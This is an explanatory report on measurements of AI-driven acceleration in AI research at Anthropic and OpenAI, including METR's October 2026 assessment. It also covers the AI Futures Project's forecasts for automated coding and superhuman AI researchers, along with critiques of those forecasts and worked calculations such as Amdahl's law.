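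According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic asks each new model to make the same kind of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Researchers' choices can't explain that rise, but the test covers only one well-defined job. Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Those tasks are closer to open-ended work, though the ones that count as hardest may have changed.

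Outside estimates of a model's 50% time horizon can also vary widely depending on who picks the tasks and why. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's suite, horizons are about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy to check and shorter on tasks randomly selected inside AI companies.

### Who had the ideas

A success rate measures performance only on tasks that someone has already chosen, so it is weak evidence of research taste. In its September report, OpenAI sorted agents' text output by research phase, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text. However, a decision to drop a project may take only a sentence, so the amount of text is a poor measure of agents' influence.

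For a November report, OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with every idea they considered central and said that models had helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea but said it only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the main ideas.

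The suggestion that rescued an idea is the most interesting evidence because it affected a real model and the researcher had reason to care whether it worked. But it comes from one person's account of a conversation, and people can misremember who thought of what or be slow to credit a tool.

Even if every successful idea were credited correctly, the share credited to agents wouldn't measure their research taste, because it also depends on how many of their ideas are tested. If researchers test 100 of their own ideas and 10 work, while they test 10 of an agent's ideas and one works, the researchers get credit for 10 of the 11 successes, although both success rates are 10%. OpenAI could record who or what proposed each idea before it is tested, hide the source from whoever decides what to test, and compare the success rates afterwards. It would then learn whether agents lack good ideas or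 their ideas are just rarely tested.

The researchers still trust themselves more than the agents to choose promising directions and to assess the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some said that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone uses it in a larger run. This fits the shadow evaluations, where agents drew confident conclusions from weak experiments.

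A pretraining researcher who claimed to know better than AI models which ideas deserve attention had no confidence that this would last. This is a single opinion, as OpenAI published no survey on the question, but the researcher works with the newest models.

People also set the direction at Anthropic. Infobae reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Anthropic uses "led" to mean that the model can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

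### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR tried to determine how much faster Anthropic's research was going, which success at separate tasks doesn't show. It published the result as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's list of evidence, which includes scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency, headcount, computing use and about 15 interviews with key staff.

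METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

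A one-time jump in progress can look like a lasting increase in speed. Suppose an index normally rises 10 points a year, and one unusually good model adds another 9. That year's gain is 19 points, 1.9 times the usual rate, but the next year's may be 10 again. thezvi says that such a jump, with Claude Mythos as the unusually good model, could explain the results from Anthropic's released models alone, but that the newer internal models rule this out because they continue the faster trend. Including them also raised the estimated speedup from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier.

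Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's other reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate general progress. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Naam thinks much of the publicly visible acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

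OpenAI's own figures give some support to that view. Its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, only 17% more than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for leading models since late 2024. The two figures cover overlapping periods and use different versions of the index, so the comparison could hide a real acceleration at OpenAI. Still, heavy use of agents evidently doesn't guarantee a doubling of the pace on this measure.

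### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR estimates that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI in research and development. If the old pace was 1, the acceleration is 0.9, and AI accounts for 0.72 of it. Without the extra help from AI, the pace would be 1.18, so AI makes progress

1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6

times as fast. If the overall figure is really 1.3 or 3, the same calculation gives 1.2 or 2.1. All of these compare today's AI help with the help that researchers already had before October 2025, so the total contribution of AI could be larger. Anthropic's own estimate in August was in the same range. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it had become less confident of this because its tests were saturating.

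The 80% is a subjective estimate, and METR's team disagreed about it. They are confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, but other explanations remain, including hiring, which Xataka mentions. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, before AI's share grew.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano put more weight on such causes. In Naam's summary of their analysis, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and how much AI contributed remains open. Suppose, for example, that a company's index rises 5 points whenever it doubles its total research effort, counting staff, experiments and data. If the company goes from doubling its effort every year to doubling it every six months, the index goes from rising 5 points a year to rising 10, even if AI does none of the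 research.

METR's result on training compute doesn't refute this, because a company can spend more on people, data and small experiments without expanding its main training runs any faster. METR did see internal data on several of these inputs, which is a good reason to take its estimate seriously. But the two explanations overlap, because companies spend money on agents. At October's list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's use comes to $2,400 a day, or $600,000 over 250 working days. It could be correct both for an economist to count this as higher spending and for METR to count its effects as acceleration by AI.

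OpenAI surveyed 101 staff about what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median respondent would trade 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If output were proportional to headcount, 60% of the team with agents would have to produce at least as much as the whole team without them, so agents would multiply each person's output by at least 1/0.6, or about 1.7. This is close to the factor of 1.6 at Anthropic, but the agreement may be a coincidence. If the remaining staff could use the freed computing power for their own experiments, losing 40% of the team would reduce output by much less than 40%, and the implied value of the agents would be lower.

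### Twelve times as productive?

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had raised similar objections to an earlier Anthropic survey, criticising its sample size and framing and noting that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

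The polls and the index can both be roughly right, because a company's progress also depends on things that agents don't speed up. Suppose that half the time needed for an advance goes to waiting for experiments and other steps that AI leaves unchanged. If AI makes the other half 12 times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 12) ≈ 1.8.

With infinitely fast agents, the factor would still be only 2.

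Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a discussion of a model, METR's Thomas Kwa considers researchers who used to spend half their time on work other than coding. If every result still needs as much of that work, they could at most double their number of results, even if coding took no time. Much of the extra code must then be worth less than the old code, perhaps because it tests ideas that nobody would have bothered with before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

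For AGI, how the agents help matters more than how much they speed up research. Staff told METR that research was going faster mainly because AI assists people, not because it contributes fully on its own. Xataka reports from the interviews that AI does not yet contribute autonomously to the most crucial parts of training. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a reply in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees. Research can therefore go twice as fast while people still make the most important choices. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

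METR also found no evidence of a shortage of computing power, data or new methods that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say where they depended on the removed material. It acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

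METR's independence makes this easier to accept. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR also published a conclusion that raises awkward questions for Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for slower progress during the investigation. OpenAI published more of its data, but nobody outside the company has checked how its classifier judged the sessions.

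According to Xataka, the passages that Anthropic removed include METR's estimates of how much training has sped up, its forecasts for future models and its breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms. The breakdown would help most in deciding between METR's explanation and the economists'. Spending would explain much of the recent gain if most of it came from buying more data, but if it came from better algorithms, researchers would still need to find out how many of those could have been developed in the same time without AI.

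## Forecasts of AGI built on these measurements

METR's investigation at Anthropic led several forecasters to bring their dates forward by years. The most detailed example is the AI Futures Project, which publishes its model, the inputs each forecaster chose, and how far each of them departs from the model's output. The group finds the term AGI too loose to forecast and mostly uses three milestones instead:

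- An automated coder can replace a company's entire coding staff.
- A superhuman AI researcher can replace the researchers too. The company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI set.

### From time horizons to automated coding

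*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the December 2025 version of the model. The model measures progress in "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. A company that doubles its training compute and finds methods that need only a third as much compute has six times as much effective compute as before. The model forecasts when coding will be automated in four steps.

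1. The forecasters take METR's record of time horizons and release dates and work out how the horizon has grown with effective compute.
2. They choose the horizon an automated coder would need, and extend the trend to find how much effective compute that takes.
3. They assume that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, which reaches 100% at that level. An estimate of how much AI already speeds up coding fixes the rest of the curve.
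4. They simulate the coming years, with computing power growing and AI doing more of the coding, until effective compute reaches the required level.

The second step is mostly guesswork. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, set the required horizon at about 130 years of human work. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo chose a lower figure, and a commenter thought even three years was far more than needed. Going from three years to 130 takes 5.4 doublings, or about 22 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

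The shape of the trend matters even more. The forecasters expect each doubling to come more easily than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is then

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months,

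after which the horizon is infinite. With a constant doubling time, the horizon would have doubled only ten times by then. METR found that changing this one assumption can move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, accept that the method has "huge weaknesses", and they now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. In their simplest version, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles every D months, so the wait for an automated coder is

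D × log₂((U_needed − 1) / (U_now − 1)).

Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and a requirement of 20. That is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The present uplift is itself in dispute, and changing only that number gives these dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low result from a METR experiment | Spring 2030 |
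| 1.2 | High result from the same experiment | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |

METR thinks its results were too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate.

Time horizons, uplift and a third method based on AI companies' revenue all gave similar dates. Lifland and colleagues found this agreement somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the threshold for each method, so it may partly reflect what they already believed.

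### How taste multiplies experiments

In the model, progress depends on both the number of experiments and their value:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput,

where throughput depends on coding labour and on computing power for experiments. A median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7, meaning that the experiments that person picks are worth 3.7 times as much on average. AI's taste improves with effective compute. The company replaces each researcher whom AI overtakes, so its average taste rises slowly at first and then quickly.

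The feedback comes from the software. If S is software efficiency, it grows at the rate

research effort / S^β,

where β measures how much harder new improvements are to find as the old ones run out. Better software raises effective compute, which improves AI's taste, which in turn raises research effort.

This loop speeds up if AI's taste improves faster than further software improvements become harder to find, and slows down if it doesn't. In the median case from December 2025, each time software becomes about 16 times as efficient, AI's taste doubles but further improvements become about 2.4 times as hard to find. Progress therefore falls to 83% of its earlier pace, and the next doubling takes 20% longer. Without more computing power or better coding, progress would gradually slow. If taste instead doubled with every ninefold gain in efficiency, the two effects would cancel. If it doubled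 after smaller gains than that, progress would accelerate, as it did in 38% of the simulations.

The inputs that decide the race have little data behind them:

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Computing power and staff | Data on the past, projections for the future |
| Growth of time horizons | Measured, on tasks much shorter than the model needs |
| Present coding uplift | Surveys and experiments that disagree |
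| Horizon or uplift needed to automate coding | Judgement |
| Whether horizon doublings get easier | Judgement |
| Gap in taste between median and top researchers | Judgement, with a survey of 12 people |
| How fast AI's taste improves | Analogy with AI's progress on other measures |
| Speedup from unlimited coding labour | Judgement, with a 90% interval from 2 to 201 times |

The tests of research judgement have not yet filled these gaps. They measure the percentage of pairs in which an AI picks the better idea, but the forecasting model requires the value of the experiments an AI would choose relative to those a median researcher would choose.

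### The November 2026 update

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their individual estimates of the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had predicted the earliest arrival of anyone in the group, giving a 50% chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029.

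Of the evidence, METR's report on Anthropic influenced Kokotajlo's group the most. The group infers from it that AI's contribution now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. That figure matches the old pace plus AI's estimated 80% share of the 90% acceleration (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. The estimate also puts AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario, although in August the group had judged overall progress to be only 70–90% as fast as the scenario predicted.

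How surprising METR's estimate is depends on where in its wide range the true value lies. At the low end, AI contributes a speedup of only about 1.2. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so that result would not have surprised him.

Lifland and colleagues turned the evidence into dates in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
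|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in research taste continues at the same pace | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

These dates agree more closely than the evidence justifies, because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic. If the company is unusual, or its measurements are too high, all the dates based on its data will be wrong. Anthropic's redactions also make the dates hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

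The February date is the least convincing. It comes from the few simulations that happened to match METR's estimate, and in the typical one, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. OpenAI's researchers don't describe their agents that way, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. When the group also required AI's contribution to have been 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later. The group can't firmly explain why its model missed the acceleration, so it's hard to know how far to trust the simulations that remain after filtering.

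Their dates have also moved a great deal before. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was 2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. The December model had pushed the group's dates back by three to five years, mainly because of changes to the model rather than new evidence. These revisions are a good reason to keep a wide range of dates in mind. Lifland's 80% interval for automated coding in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

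Some people who share the group's worries think its timeline is too short. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Erdil's longer forecast

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, debated Kokotajlo later in November. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. An intelligence explosion here means very rapid growth in AI's abilities caused by AI improving AI. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

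The two men's forecasts are closer than the dates 2027 and 2040 suggest. Full automation probably requires more than research ability, including robots, factories and companies willing to change how they work, so it could come years after an AI that beats every expert. Both agreed that their probabilities aren't hugely different. Erdil's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, so evidence four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that isn't would raise his probability to 50%.

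Erdil explained his longer timelines in an earlier podcast with Matthew Barnett. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, they mainly disagreed about whether agency is a much harder problem than specialised intelligence. Erdil thought it was, and expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to transform the economy, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. In Erdil's view, a model can prove famous theorems and still be far from able to run a project, because it has mastered the kind of thinking people find hard but not the kind they find easy.

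Events since then have weakened the argument without refuting it. Agents can now work for days on large programs, which is a form of agency, and Erdil has moved his own forecast dates much earlier. But the longest successful runs have had clear goals and quick feedback, and the agents that worked on unpublished research questions failed roughly as Erdil's argument predicts, by not recovering when their first ideas didn't work.

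Economists offer a separate reason for longer timelines. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The AI Futures model already accounts for this through β, so the disagreement is about how large β is compared with the growth of AI's taste. The median case from December shows that moderately strong diminishing returns can stop taste alone from causing an intelligence explosion.

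### Naam's comparison with real work

In November the technologist Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, challenged forecasts that start from time horizons. For the newest models, which METR's tasks can't measure well, people often infer the horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon:

horizon = h₀ × 2^((ECI − ECI₀) / 5),

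where h₀ and ECI₀ belong to a model with a known horizon. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is about four hours, so a model ten points above it should manage 16 hours.

At 80% success, the conversion gives horizons of about 8.8 and 6.2 hours. Naam found that the first is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure of 16 minutes and the second is 41 times Google's nine minutes.

An error in the conversion can't explain much of this gap. The 8.8-hour estimate is only 1.1 doublings, or about six ECI points, above Mythos Preview's measured four hours. If a doubling took seven points instead of five, the gap at OpenAI would shrink from 33-fold to about 26-fold. Even the measured four hours is 15 times OpenAI's figure, though it comes from a different company's model.

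A better reply is that METR measures how long tasks take outsiders, who are much slower than people who know the project. This could account for most of the gap, unless OpenAI's estimates are also for newcomers.

Messy work probably explains some of the rest. Redwood Research has seen AI with fairly simple scaffolds complete programming tasks that would take people months or even years, when the results were easy to check. The same generation of models has an 80% horizon of minutes in a laboratory's daily work. OpenAI's figure already allows for ambiguous requests and broken tools, so the remaining difference must come from other difficulties, such as unwritten requirements or code that only a few people understand.

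Neither reply makes the gap irrelevant, because a company that wants to replace its engineers needs AI that can do the messy work. A forecast therefore depends on whether its required horizon already allows for the gap. Lifland's 130 years on METR's scale, divided by 33, is about four years of real work, which is still a demanding standard. A requirement of three years shrinks to about a month, and AI that could handle only month-long projects couldn't replace a company's engineers.

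If the gap is growing, as Naam argues, a fixed allowance can't correct for it. This objection is weaker against the November update, which relies mainly on estimates of how fast Anthropic is progressing. But those estimates also use well-specified tasks, so a similar gap could affect them.

### How much the slowest part matters

The calculation that reconciled Anthropic's staff polls with its index is a case of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to predict how much a faster component will speed up a whole program. If AI speeds up a share p of research by a factor s and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speedup is

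1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

If AI makes 90% of the work 100 times as fast, the work as a whole goes about 9 times as fast. Even if AI did that 90% instantly, the whole would go only 10 times as fast. If AI makes only 50% of the work 100 times as fast, the whole goes about twice as fast.

The law explains why Lifland and colleagues consider making overall progress 1.7 times as fast much more impressive than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If experiments that AI can't speed up take half of the time, employees have to become 5.7 times as productive to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

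It also shows how progress could stay modest for a long time and then jump. Raising the automated share from 90% to 99%, at the same hundredfold speed, lifts the overall speedup from 9 to 50. Two people could agree that AI has sped up research about 1.7 times so far and still expect very different things next year because they disagree about how soon the last few tasks will be automated. If Patel is right that AI research resembles the mathematics that models are good at, few tasks should remain unautomated for long. Garicano and Imas give reasons to expect a slower pace even then.

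Research isn't quite like a computer program, because people can work around a bottleneck. When computing power is short and coding is cheap, a laboratory can write more efficient experiments or choose questions that need smaller ones. The AI Futures model therefore combines computing power C and coding labour L with a more flexible formula:

throughput = (α C^ρ + (1 − α) L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number ρ determines how well coding labour and computing power can substitute for each other, and α is the weight on computing power. When ρ is −1 and computing power is fixed, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law. The forecasters' median value for ρ is −0.155. At that value, if the two inputs have equal weight, a hundredfold increase in effective coding labour multiplies throughput by 6.7, compared with 2 under Amdahl's law. Nobody has measured ρ when coding labour is anywhere near this plentiful, so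 the forecasters are extrapolating from how companies work with scarce human coders.

Better research taste is another way to get around the bottleneck, so the model's fastest scenarios depend on it. Evidence about coding speed alone therefore can't settle the argument.

### Results that would change the forecasts

The February 2027 date will be tested first. If Anthropic's staff still choose the important experiments that spring and AI's contribution is still about 1.7, the filtered model was wrong. The simpler extrapolations could not be ruled out until the end of the year. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by then, so its absence would be strong evidence against his view.

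Erdil expects AI in 2027 to beat any game on the Steam store and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Successes like these shouldn't move him towards Kokotajlo's view, because he already predicts them. Given his reasons, he should be more persuaded if agents recovered from failed ideas on open research questions as often as skilled people do. It would also be strong evidence if a second company's progress had doubled because of AI and the company had published enough data for outsiders to check.

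More of the records that OpenAI already publishes would be enough to test Naam's claim. If the company's 80% horizon starts to double every 3.6 months, the rate in METR's latest trend, it will rise from 16 minutes in October 2026 to about two hours and 40 minutes a year later. If it takes a year to double, it will reach 32 minutes, and the gap between forecasts based on benchmark horizons and performance on real work will have widened.
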